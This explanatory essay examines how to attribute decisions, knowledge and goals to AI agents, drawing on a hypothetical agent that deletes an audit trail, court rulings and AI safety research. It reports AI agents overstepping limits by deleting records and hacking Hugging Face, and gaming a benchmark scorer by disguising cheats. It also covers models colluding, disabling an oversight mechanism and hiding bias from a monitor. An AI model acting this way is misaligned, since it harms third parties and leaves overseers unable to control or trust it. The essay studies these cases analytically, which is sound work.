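| An informed person approves it | The model | The agent decided what to propose, and the person decided to delete the audit trail | The person and the agent together |
| A person who handles 200 calls an hour approves it | The model | The agent decided to delete an old log, and the person perhaps decided only to let the call through | The agent, with the person's permission |
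| Nobody ever runs it | The model | It depends on why the command stayed a draft | Nobody |
| The harness alters it and then runs it | The model and the author of the rule that alters it | The agent decided to delete the log, and the author of the rule decided what every deletion involves | The agent, which also did something the model never requested |

In the automatic version, no person decided to delete this log. The AI deleted the audit trail, but it did not decide to delete the audit trail, because nothing in the agent's input identified the file.

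The person in the second version needs more than an approve button to make an informed decision. Suppose the harness shows her the command and a note that the file is the company's record of who changed what, and she is free to refuse. If she approves the command, she decides to delete the audit trail. This is the only version in which anyone makes that decision, and the person makes it, not the AI. Without the note, she would have decided to delete an old log, as the agent did. A person who approves a request decides on the action only as it has been described to her or as she can work out for herself.

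The agent still played a part, even though the reviewer approved its request. When a civil servant drafts a letter and a minister signs it, the minister decides whether it goes out, but the draft has usually narrowed the options. Likewise, the reviewer saw a request to delete one file and may never have considered the temporary folder.

The third version is harder. At 200 calls an hour, the reviewer has 18 seconds for each. That is enough to read a short command but not to find out what an unfamiliar file contains. Suppose such a check takes two minutes. If one call in ten needs it, the checks take 40 minutes of every hour, leaving just under seven seconds for each of the other calls. If three in ten need it, each hour's calls require two hours of checks. So whether she can decide depends partly on how well the harness sorts the calls before she sees them.

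Neither speed nor a high approval rate is enough to show that the person approving decided nothing. An experienced editor can reject a bad headline in two seconds, and two reviewers with the same approval rate can differ in how many damaging calls they stop. Suppose each reviewer handles 1,000 calls, ten of which would do damage, and approves 990. The first refuses nine of the damaging calls and one harmless one. The second refuses ten calls at random, so on average she stops one damaging call for every 10,000 calls she reviews, or one every 50 hours of work.

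A company could check whether a reviewer is deciding or only approving by adding test calls to her queue, including some to delete a file clearly labelled as an audit trail. If she refuses far more of those, her answers depend on what the calls would do, and she is deciding, however quickly. If the label makes no difference, it is accurate to say that she approved a deletion but not that she decided on it, though she may have decided earlier to approve anything that looks routine. Whoever set the pace of 200 calls an hour decided how much attention each one would get.

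In the fourth version, the log survives, so nobody deleted it. Whether the agent decided to delete it depends on why the command never ran. If the harness blocked it, the agent may have decided and failed, like an administrator whose screen freezes just before she presses the key. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that criminal law also recognizes that someone can have a purpose that circumstances stop her from achieving. But the company might instead use the agent only to draft commands, which an administrator then runs or ignores, and might explain this in the prompt. In that case the agent decided only what to suggest, not whether to delete the log. The draft could be worded identically in both cases, so an investigator can't tell from the text alone whether the agent tried to delete something.

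In the last version, the agent does something that the model does not. Suppose the company has a rule that deleting a file must also delete its backup, to avoid keeping customers' data too long. The model requests the removal of one file. The harness adds the backup to the command and runs it, and now nobody can recover the audit trail. The model's output never mentioned the backup, so it would be false to say that the model deleted it or meant to. Yet the agent did delete it, because the harness is part of the agent. If the harness then returns only "no error", the agent's later messages will describe a smaller deletion than the one it made. If the company writes only that "the AI" destroyed both copies, its engineers may try to retrain the model instead of changing the deletion rule.

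### When preparing counts as deciding

Courts have had to say where preparation ends and decision begins, because some legal rights apply only to decisions. The best-known European case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also said that it only provided information and that its business partners made the actual decisions, which is the same argument as saying that a model only proposes.

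Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A German court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating a person's credit score was already such a decision. The CJEU (2023) ruled that it is if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

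The regulation doesn't define "decision", and the court found the concept broad enough to include the result of a calculation. According to the German court's findings, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan in almost all cases. The court also reasoned that treating the score as only a "preparatory act" would generally leave the customer without the explanation that the law requires for automated decisions. SCHUFA would not have to give one, because it would not have made the decision, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

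The argument about the missing explanation gives the law a good reason to use the word "decision" broadly, but it doesn't show that calculating a score settles anything. The facts about the bank come closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. If a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, little is left to decide once the bank receives it. But the refusal rate alone can't establish this, for the same reason that a reviewer's approval rate can't. A bank might investigate every applicant itself and nearly always reach the same answer as the score without relying on it. The test is whether the bank would have refused the same people if their scores had been different.

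The ruling also places the duties on the credit agency rather than treating any software as a decision-maker in its own right. The court didn't ask whether SCHUFA's program had intentions or whether any employee had thought about this customer. So a decision can exist in law even if nobody decided anything in the everyday sense.

*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) points out that the same credit score may be a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion, but not when another weighs it along with other evidence. This is awkward for credit agencies, which have to give people certain information before processing their data, when they can't yet know how their customers will use the score. The article suggests treating credit scores as decisions in every case, and mentions an American law that requires agencies to disclose scores however lenders use them.

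The same is true of the disk agent. The same command settles what happens to the log if the harness runs everything, but only what to propose if an informed person reads it first. An investigator can find out afterwards what happened to the command, but a supplier would struggle to promise in advance that its product never makes decisions, because it doesn't control how its customers set up the review.

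Later European law has made it harder to rely on a reviewer who approves everything. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) concludes from decisions of national courts and data protection authorities that human review doesn't count if it is rubber-stamping, in which the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. The reviewer with 18 seconds has the authority to refuse, but she lacks criteria unless someone has told her which files matter, and even then she needs time to apply them.

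Mike also argues that several automated steps can together amount to a decision when their combined effect on someone is large enough. This fits AI agents well, since each pass of the disk agent's loop seems minor on its own. In a February 2025 ruling about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people must receive an intelligible explanation of how a company scored them, even when the company claims that its method is a trade secret. That case is about what follows once something counts as an automated decision, not about what counts as one.

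Article 22 protects individuals, so it would be relevant to the disk case only if losing the log seriously affected someone, such as an employee whose innocence the log would have proved.

### Whose knowledge and intentions count

The CJEU could rule on who had made a decision without asking what anyone knew or intended. Other legal questions depend on what someone knew or intended, so a court has to identify whose state of mind to examine.

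In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered contracts that algorithms had made automatically on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. A software error on the platform had given a trading company, B2C2, a windfall, and Quoine had reversed the trades. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of the judges held Quoine liable for reversing them. Quoine had relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which can release someone from a contract if they were mistaken about it and the other side knew. Because a program made B2C2's side of each trade, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

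As RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains, the majority reasoned that an algorithm works within limits its programmer sets and will generally do only what he programmed it to do. They therefore asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that mistake. The court found that B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had no such actual knowledge, according to Asia Law Network.

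This approach works when a person wrote the rule that led to the result, but nobody wrote such a rule in the disk case. A court that examined the intentions of the people who set up the disk agent would find that they meant to let the agent use the shell but had no intention about old logs.

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses this difficulty by distinguishing deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, from non-deterministic ones. But the court's reasoning applies when someone chose the rules and could have worked out what they would do, and determinism doesn't guarantee that. Even when an operator makes a language model deterministic, its developers can't tell from their code which file it will delete.

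Another part of the judgment is more useful for AI agents. The trial court had considered the programmer's state of mind only at the time he wrote the software. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the appeal court extended the period up to the moment the contract was formed. Suppose an engineer at the company noticed in May that the agent had deleted an old log on another server, but left its permissions unchanged. In June it deleted the audit trail. She did not know the agent might delete logs when she set it up, but she found out while she could still have prevented the loss. *Quoine* was about knowledge of another party's mistake, so it supports counting her knowledge only by analogy. Still, her knowledge seems more relevant than that of the model's developers, who had probably never heard of the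 company.

Gervais and Nay instead propose treating some of what AI systems do as intentional for particular legal purposes, without claiming that the systems have minds. They argue that intent in law has never depended only on what goes on in someone's head. In an American case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed that he had been joking. The court held him to it because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. American courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company.

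Gervais and Nay separate three matters that they think people confuse. Status is about whether something is a legal person with rights. Attribution is about how the law assigns intent and responsibility, and governance is about managing the risks through regulation, liability and insurance. A court can attribute intent to what an AI system did, and hold a company responsible for it, while denying that the system is a person. They would have courts consider five factors:

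- **Autonomy.** How far did the system's behaviour go beyond what people had told it to do?
- **Persistence.** Did it keep pursuing an objective and adapt when it met obstacles?
- **Reliance.** Did its developers design it in a way that would lead people to trust it?
- **Opacity.** Is it impossible to reconstruct why it behaved as it did?
- **Context.** Did it operate where the risks are high or the people it affects are vulnerable?

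The disk agent scores highly on autonomy, since nobody told it to delete anything, and on persistence, since it found a way around the full disk. Both are also evidence of intention in the ordinary sense, but the other three factors are not. If nobody can explain an agent's output, or it works in a hospital, that is a reason to make somebody pay, but not evidence that the agent intended anything. So if a court ruled that the agent had deleted the log intentionally for the purposes of a damages claim, the ruling would hardly support the incident report's use of "decided". Gervais and Nay would accept this, since they say that the factors justify attribution but don't establish what the system intended. On their view, the same system may meet the standard for one area of law and fail it for another.

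A court that adopted the proposal would still have to choose how to describe the act. The same deletion could be called "intentionally deleted an old log", which suggests poor record-keeping, or "intentionally destroyed audit records", which suggests a cover-up. The court couldn't use the five factors to choose between these descriptions, though the consequences for the company could be very different.

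Gervais and Nay don't want the AI system to bear the responsibility. Under the law of agency, which governs what people do on each other's behalf, someone who delegates a broad task usually takes the risk of how it is carried out, even if it is done in a way she didn't foresee. The company could therefore be liable for the lost records even though nobody wanted to lose them. For criminal law, where punishment presupposes blame, Gervais and Nay advise asking whether someone deployed the AI system while consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, rather than attributing intent to the system.

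### Whether the whole arrangement is the agent

Arguably, the whole arrangement of model, harness, user and company deleted the audit trail, rather than the model or any one person. The model could select a file but needed the harness to remove it, and the harness couldn't select one itself. The user set the deadline, and the company gave permission. If any one of them had been missing, the audit trail would probably still exist.

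The sociologist Bruno Latour held a view of this kind. Timaite and Castelle explain in *Agents without Agency* that, for Latour, an actor is whatever makes a difference to what happens, which can include a hammer or a list. By that standard, the full disk was also an actor, since an emptier one would have saved the log. The view therefore needs a way to separate contributors from circumstances.

Timaite and Castelle prefer an account by the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means being able to control whether something happens, compose what one does, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others evaluate what one does, and that one has entitlements and obligations. Several parties can share these elements of agency. Someone who walks to work has nearly all of them. If she sits behind the wheel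 of a self-driving car instead, the car steers, its manufacturer designed how it steers, and people argue about who should answer for a crash.

In the disk case, the model composed the command, and the harness and its permissions controlled whether it ran. Nobody anticipated that the company would want this particular log. The company had granted permission to use the shell, was obliged to keep its records, and will get the blame. This is the best argument for looking at the whole arrangement, because a search for a single agent misses that the company must answer for a command composed by a model that can't.

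Timaite and Castelle regard agency as something people attribute to each other and sometimes to machines, not as a property that an individual has in any amount. On their view, treating something as an agent means expecting it to answer for what it does. They ask whether users would blame an AI agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one back. To the extent that these questions sound absurd, they think, today's AI agents have little agency. In Chai and Railton's profile of capacities, by contrast, agency is something a system has to various degrees. The two views may be less opposed than they look, since Chai and Railton describe what a system can do, while Timaite and Castelle describe its standing among people.

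If agency is a matter of attribution, however, the company's incident report might become true simply because the company attributes the decision to the AI and its readers accept this. Timaite and Castelle could answer that attributing agency to something that can't be held to account is empty. That would rule out the company's sentence, but for a reason unrelated to what happened on the server. There are facts about which file the command named, whether anyone read it, and whether the agent would have deleted the file if there had been space, and they don't depend on what people attribute to whom. The attribution view is more convincing about who has to answer for the deletion than about how the deletion happened.

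Critics worry that if everyone acted, nobody will be responsible. The supplier can say it only provided a model that writes text, the engineers that they only wrote a harness that runs permitted commands, the reviewer that they had only 18 seconds, and the user that they just wanted a report uploaded by noon. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by presenting their products as the ones that acted. Gervais and Nay see a similar danger if the law instead gives no significance to what an AI system does, because each person involved can then use the system's autonomy as an excuse.

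The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the description is false. Sometimes many people did contribute to a loss, and one person's responsibility doesn't shrink just because others share it. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, each is as much to blame as if he had been alone. The danger comes from leaving it unclear who had to do what. In Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the Paper*, a researcher introducing his framework for shared action between people and AI argues that accountability can erode even when people remain involved, because their roles become blurred. He proposes examining who takes the initiative, how far the delegated decisions extend, who supervises them and who is responsible. The company could have settled in advance who was responsible, for instance with a rule that whoever gives the agent access to a folder is responsible for what is lost from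 it.

Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, suggests filling such gaps with an explicit fiction. He holds that AI agents aren't really accountable for anything, but that developers can set up a fiction in which they are, much as children can agree that the floor is lava. The fiction may make the agent responsible for a harmful result, or it may specify that the agent is not responsible, which would make it clear that the developer, the company using the agent or the user is. Specifying that the agent is not responsible would help, though a plain rule about who is responsible would help just as much. Making the agent responsible would not solve the practical problem, because the agent can't pay the fine if a regulator penalizes the company for the gap in its records.

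## What tests and incidents show about the goals of AI agents

The company can't predict whether its agent will delete something else next month just by settling who has to pay for the lost records. It also needs to know what the agent was trying to achieve and whether it would pursue the same aim in other circumstances. An intention explains a series of acts only if it lasts through them. If the disk agent's aim changed with every pass, the aim of making room would explain why it deleted the log but wouldn't help predict what it would do next.

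### Why one act fits many goals

A person's actions depend on her beliefs as well as her goals, so any action is compatible with several combinations of the two. An agent that wanted to upload the report and took the log for an unimportant file would have deleted the log. So would an agent that recognised the log as the audit trail and wanted to destroy it, or one that wanted a tidy log folder and didn't care about the report. The evidence doesn't determine which explanation is true, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

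Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change our confidence, makes the problem precise. If *A* is the act, and *B* and *G* stand for a belief and a goal, we can compare two pairs like this:

P(B₁, G₁ | A) / P(B₂, G₂ | A) = [P(A | B₁, G₁) / P(A | B₂, G₂)] × [P(B₁, G₁) / P(B₂, G₂)]

The first fraction on the right compares how probable the act was under each pair, and the second compares how plausible the pairs were beforehand. If the deletion had a probability of 0.7 under both pairs, the first fraction is 1, and the deletion doesn't change the odds.

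When the administrator deletes a log, her colleagues can judge her intent mainly from what they already know about her likely wants and beliefs. Few people want to destroy audit trails, and her colleagues can find out whether she had opened the file. Nobody knows as much about what a model is likely to want. Its beliefs are a little easier to infer, because the harness keeps everything the model received during the task, and nothing in that record identified the file as a log. But the record doesn't include what the model learned in training.

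Researchers have the same problem when they try to build a detector for deceptive models. To test it, they need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that these labels depend on claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which are hard to establish at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst. To illustrate this, it contrasts animals with a poker player. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but the poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think.

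A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play is harder to classify. It may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. The owner can test this by looking plainly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

The paper discusses a language model in a similar position. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't penalise. The summaries alone can't show whether it planned to hide what it was doing or acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people. The paper considers the reflex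 more likely because the training was so narrow.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. If a model contradicts something it wrote in another conversation, it may be lying, or the new prompt may have changed its belief. In the second case, a researcher who assumes that its beliefs stayed the same will wrongly conclude that it has a deceptive goal.

### Apes and schemers

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute think that research on AI scheming has been too quick to choose among such explanations. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people would not want the system to have. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

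Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have combined two signs to name something new, or she may have named the water and the bird separately. Patterson, who raised a gorilla called Koko, claimed in 1978 that language was no longer unique to humans.

The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped for similar results with his chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right ones. Nim's best-known "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Perhaps Nim had learned only that more signing brought food sooner.

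Summerfield and colleagues think research on ape language went wrong for four reasons: researchers were excited by an astonishing idea, had strong reasons to want it to be true, relied on anecdotes without proper controls, and had no theory of what would count as language. They think many studies of AI scheming aren't rigorous enough to support strong claims either way.

In one experiment, the prompt gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then found information that its developers wanted something else and that it could disable an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes disabled it, which the experimenters called scheming. But the models may simply have been following an emphatic instruction. Repeating the experiment without the emphasis would help separate the two explanations, just as a silent trainer would have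 helped with Nim.

Summerfield and colleagues also quote a claim that transcripts made it very clear that models "understand that they are scheming". That wording attributes both a belief and a goal to the models, when the experiment was supposed to find out whether they had either. Summerfield and colleagues recommend using mentalistic language only where the evidence warrants it. They also distinguish capability from propensity. A model that disables a safeguard when instructed to has shown that it can do so, but not that it tends to.

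They don't dismiss the risk of scheming, and they accept that agents already form goals nobody gave them, such as downloading a software library to finish a coding task. The disk agent's goal of freeing space was another example. Models are also easier to test than apes. Researchers can return a model to almost exactly the same situation a hundred times and change one detail, which Terrace couldn't do with Nim, so they have less excuse for relying on anecdotes.

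### A goal in a grid

Mario Giulianelli, one of Summerfield's co-authors, led a study with more of these controls, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It examines how far a model's behaviour is organised around a goal and discusses two earlier measures of this. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measured how well one can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it is maximising some quantity. Everitt and colleagues (2025) took the agent's abilities into account, because an agent may fail at something it is trying to do.

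Arghal and colleagues put GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in a square grid with walls and an exit. The model received a text map of the whole grid and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The researchers counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest route to the exit.

The model made 97.3% of its moves correctly on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the exit, did not significantly change its accuracy. A habit such as "keep going right" could have produced good results on some grids, as it did for the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, but it would have failed when the grid was rotated.

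The researchers then added a key:

| Grid | Use of the key | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Necessary | It fetched the key and reached the exit in every run |
| There is no door | None | It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key |
| Two routes are equally short, and one has a key on it | None | It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs |

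The locked door provides good evidence for a goal, since the model had to go somewhere else first to reach the exit. But the goal of reaching the exit doesn't explain the detours towards a useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the prompt. In the grids with two routes, the model reached the exit in 71.4% of runs when the key was there and 75.5% when it wasn't. With about a hundred pairs of runs, chance could easily produce that difference.

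An agent on a server may have similar tendencies. If its training included many examples of people clearing old logs to free up a full disk, it might tend to delete logs even when a better solution was available. The goal of uploading the report would still explain most of its steps, but not why it chose that file.

To get separate evidence of what the model believed, Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity just before the model started reasoning. The probe identified roughly 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. It was imprecise about walls, but its best guesses for the positions of the model and the exit were, on average, less than two squares out. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed map.

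This addresses underdetermination directly. An observer who sees only a wrong move can't tell whether the model had lost track of the exit or wasn't heading for it. Reading the model's beliefs independently leaves fewer goals that fit the move. But the figure is less impressive than it looks, because on an open floor two of the four directions often lead towards the exit, so a wrong move can happen to be correct according to an inaccurate map. In mazes with only one route, the proportion fell to 37.4%.

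The researchers also found little evidence that the model used the map their probe could read. When they replaced the activity in a single layer of the network, the model's choice of moves didn't change. It changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, so they leave open whether the map causes the moves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had many more options than a model in a grid, and nobody had designed the situation to reveal their goals.

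OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that escalated on 11 July and gave them access to private data. Hugging Face had shut them out by 13 July.

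In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI said the models were intent on finding a solution to the benchmark and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*.

Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents' main motive was to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked. Its best evidence is that the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task within hours of the first messages. If they had wanted only the flags, they could have submitted them and stopped, more than a day before anyone attacked Hugging Face.

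The agents kept going because they expected a further check. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they wrote that the scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out.

The agents also warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because the scorer might find it in the record. This warning doesn't fit a goal of stealing the flag.

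The two motives lead to different expectations:

| What the records show | If the agents mainly wanted answers | If they mainly wanted to get past the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| They could work out any flag within hours, but continued for days | Surprising | Expected |
| Some avoided seeing the flag for their own task | Surprising | Expected |
| Before the attack, most of their joint work was on making a cheat look legitimate | Surprising | Expected |
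| On Hugging Face, they looked for solutions and for records of other runs | Expected | Expected, since these might reveal how the scorer worked |

The last row shows why the attack alone couldn't settle the question. OpenAI's first account fitted the break-in, and the difference was visible only in the days before it.

Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits, and tag each one's reasons, with more than one tag allowed. They tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting a solution or the records of other runs. When limited to one main motive per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check this work in detail. Nearly all the agents seem to have had both kinds of reason, so "to understand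 the scorer, not to steal answers" is accurate about the emphasis but oversimplifies the motives of many agents. The order of events is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how an AI model interpreted another model's reasons.

Both motives also serve the goal of passing the task, as we can see by repeatedly asking Anscombe's question, "Why?" An agent attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. It wanted to learn about the scorer to make a cheat look legitimate, and it wanted the cheat to look legitimate so that it would pass the task. The attack resulted from an ordinary goal combined with a false belief. The belief had some basis. In the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter pointed out that the benchmark's public code does penalise answers that an agent first finds by an unintended route.

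### What the evidence leaves open

The goal of passing its own task doesn't explain everything an agent did. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others information. One agent wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and added "Sacrifice rational." It then agreed to end its run early to help the others learn more, although it had a large budget left.

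That decision fits at least three explanations. The agent may have wanted to help the others. It may have treated their requests as instructions, since OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Or it may have believed that the scorer would fail it anyway, so it had nothing to lose. Evidence from agents that still expected to pass would help separate these explanations. One such agent put its own task first. It had prepared an experiment on the scorer for the others' benefit, but cancelled it minutes before submitting, after writing that the risk to its own task was too high.

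Much of this depends on the agents' written reasoning, which can be made up. In one case, researchers steered a model towards a tool call, and the model invented a wish and attributed it to the user. Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, calls the agents' reasoning an "operative fiction", meaning that it mattered to what happened but was not a faithful account of the computation. This seems right about the messages in particular, because an agent that was assigned a job in a message often did it, whatever had produced the message.

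There is also some reason to think the agents weren't disguising their aims. Many were interested in falsifying the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. But a model can be wrong about its reasons even when it has no motive to hide them.

More fundamentally, the investigators couldn't rerun the internal model that about 95% of the agents ran on, because OpenAI had since deactivated it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as a research prototype that the company hadn't intended to release. The investigators would have learned most by telling some agents that only the flag counted and others that the scorer would read everything. If the first group had submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, the motive would have been much clearer. The formal test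 for intended effects requires the same comparison.

Wijk and colleagues relied instead on GPT-5.6 Sol to read records often millions of tokens long. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Washoe's trainers had a similar weakness. Commenters on LessWrong also objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates and questions and could redact the report. The investigators had already written in the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so.

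Their instructions also excluded the question of how the motives had arisen in training. METR considers this question central and wants companies to find out what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Whether the agents went rogue

Several newspapers reported that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks that such language makes the challenge of controlling AI "much harder than it already is". Seth also said that the agents in a separate case, involving Anthropic, had done exactly what people told them to do. That would not describe the Hugging Face attack well, because the agents were told to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote that Hugging Face was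 outside the task. One agent wrote that the activity was malicious and refused to join.

The dispute grew when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as the rise and fall of three agent "civilizations", using phrases such as "brave comrades". Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* reports Seth's reply that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". Water can flow around obstacles, but it never flows uphill to reach a lower valley on the other side. The agents spent days on work that earned them no marks because it might later help them pass, and a description that leaves out this purpose can't explain why they did the work.

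The economist Christian Catalini objected, also in Axios, that talk of agents with evil intent hides the real cause, which is that developers had repeatedly trained them to do well on benchmarks. He is probably right about the cause, but that doesn't show that the agents have no goals. Training can explain why an agent has a goal, just as years of coaching can explain why a chess player wants to win.

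Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* makes the stronger complaint that headlines about rogue models leave out OpenAI's decisions to remove the model's security restrictions and test it on a machine with a network connection. Without those human decisions, the attack would probably not have happened. A report that mentions only the agents' goals is therefore incomplete, but OpenAI's decisions alone can't explain why agents that already had the answers kept going. Explaining the attack by OpenAI's decisions suggests better isolation, while explaining it by the agents' goals suggests removing the impossible tasks and making clear how the scorer works.

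On the other side, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with Patel's essay but not with the investigation, told Axios that the agents aren't humans but that it is "extremely hard to talk about what went on" without human terms. That difficulty alone doesn't make the terms true. They also have to help predict what the agents do, which can be checked. Someone who had read the agents' messages only up to 10 July and thought they wanted answers would have expected them to submit their flags. A reader who thought they wanted to get past the scorer would have correctly expected them to keep looking for information about it wherever they could find some.

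She wouldn't have predicted an attack on Hugging Face specifically. The LessWrong team similarly wrote in its note on the report that earlier warnings had described resourceful, deceptive agents in outline but not the details of how they would reason. Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Wijk and colleagues also already knew what had happened when they assigned the motives, and it is easier to find a goal that fits known events than to predict what will happen next.

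An agent's goals can be described without drama. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agrees with Seth about Patel's style and would prefer something closer to a crash report. But a crash report about human pilots also states what the crew were trying to do, without calling them brave. "The agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked" is equally dry. "Went rogue" also suggests that the agents had broken their loyalty and found a new master, when they were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them.

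### Observations that support a goal

Three behaviors help show that an agent has a particular goal: it persists after obstacles, switches methods while pursuing the same goal, and stops once it has reached it.

Persistence is the easiest sign of a goal to observe, but also the weakest. The Hugging Face agents kept going for days as one approach after another failed, but Nim also kept signing until he got his orange. A harness also keeps calling the model as long as its outputs contain tool calls, so an agent that repeats a failed command fifty times may have a goal or may be stuck.

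A change of means is harder to explain by habit. When the disk agent's first upload failed, it cleared space instead of resending the request. When a door was locked, the model in the grid went away from the exit to fetch a key. But observers have to say what the end is before they see the new means, or they can find an end to fit any behavior. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and joined in the hope of finding something useful. The AI agents that tagged these agents' motives marked 44 of the 100 as exploring opportunistically. It would therefore be a mistake to read a precise plan into everything these agents did.

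The moment an agent stops is the most useful evidence for telling its possible goals apart, because different goals are complete at different moments. The Hugging Face agents didn't stop when they could work out any flag, so getting the flags can't have been their whole aim. But nobody saw them stop because they had achieved their aim. They never found a general way past the scorer they imagined, and a large share of the runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the agents shut them down. The drop in activity after that is therefore not evidence that they had lost interest. The grid can't provide the missing evidence either, because a run ended automatically when the model reached the exit.

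The disk agent stopped deleting files after the second upload succeeded. It could have requested more deletions, but its next output was a message to the user. This would be expected if it had deleted the log to make room, but not if it had wanted a tidy folder. One run is weak evidence, but the company can easily repeat the test on a copy of the server, with several old logs and a disk where deleting one of them frees enough space.
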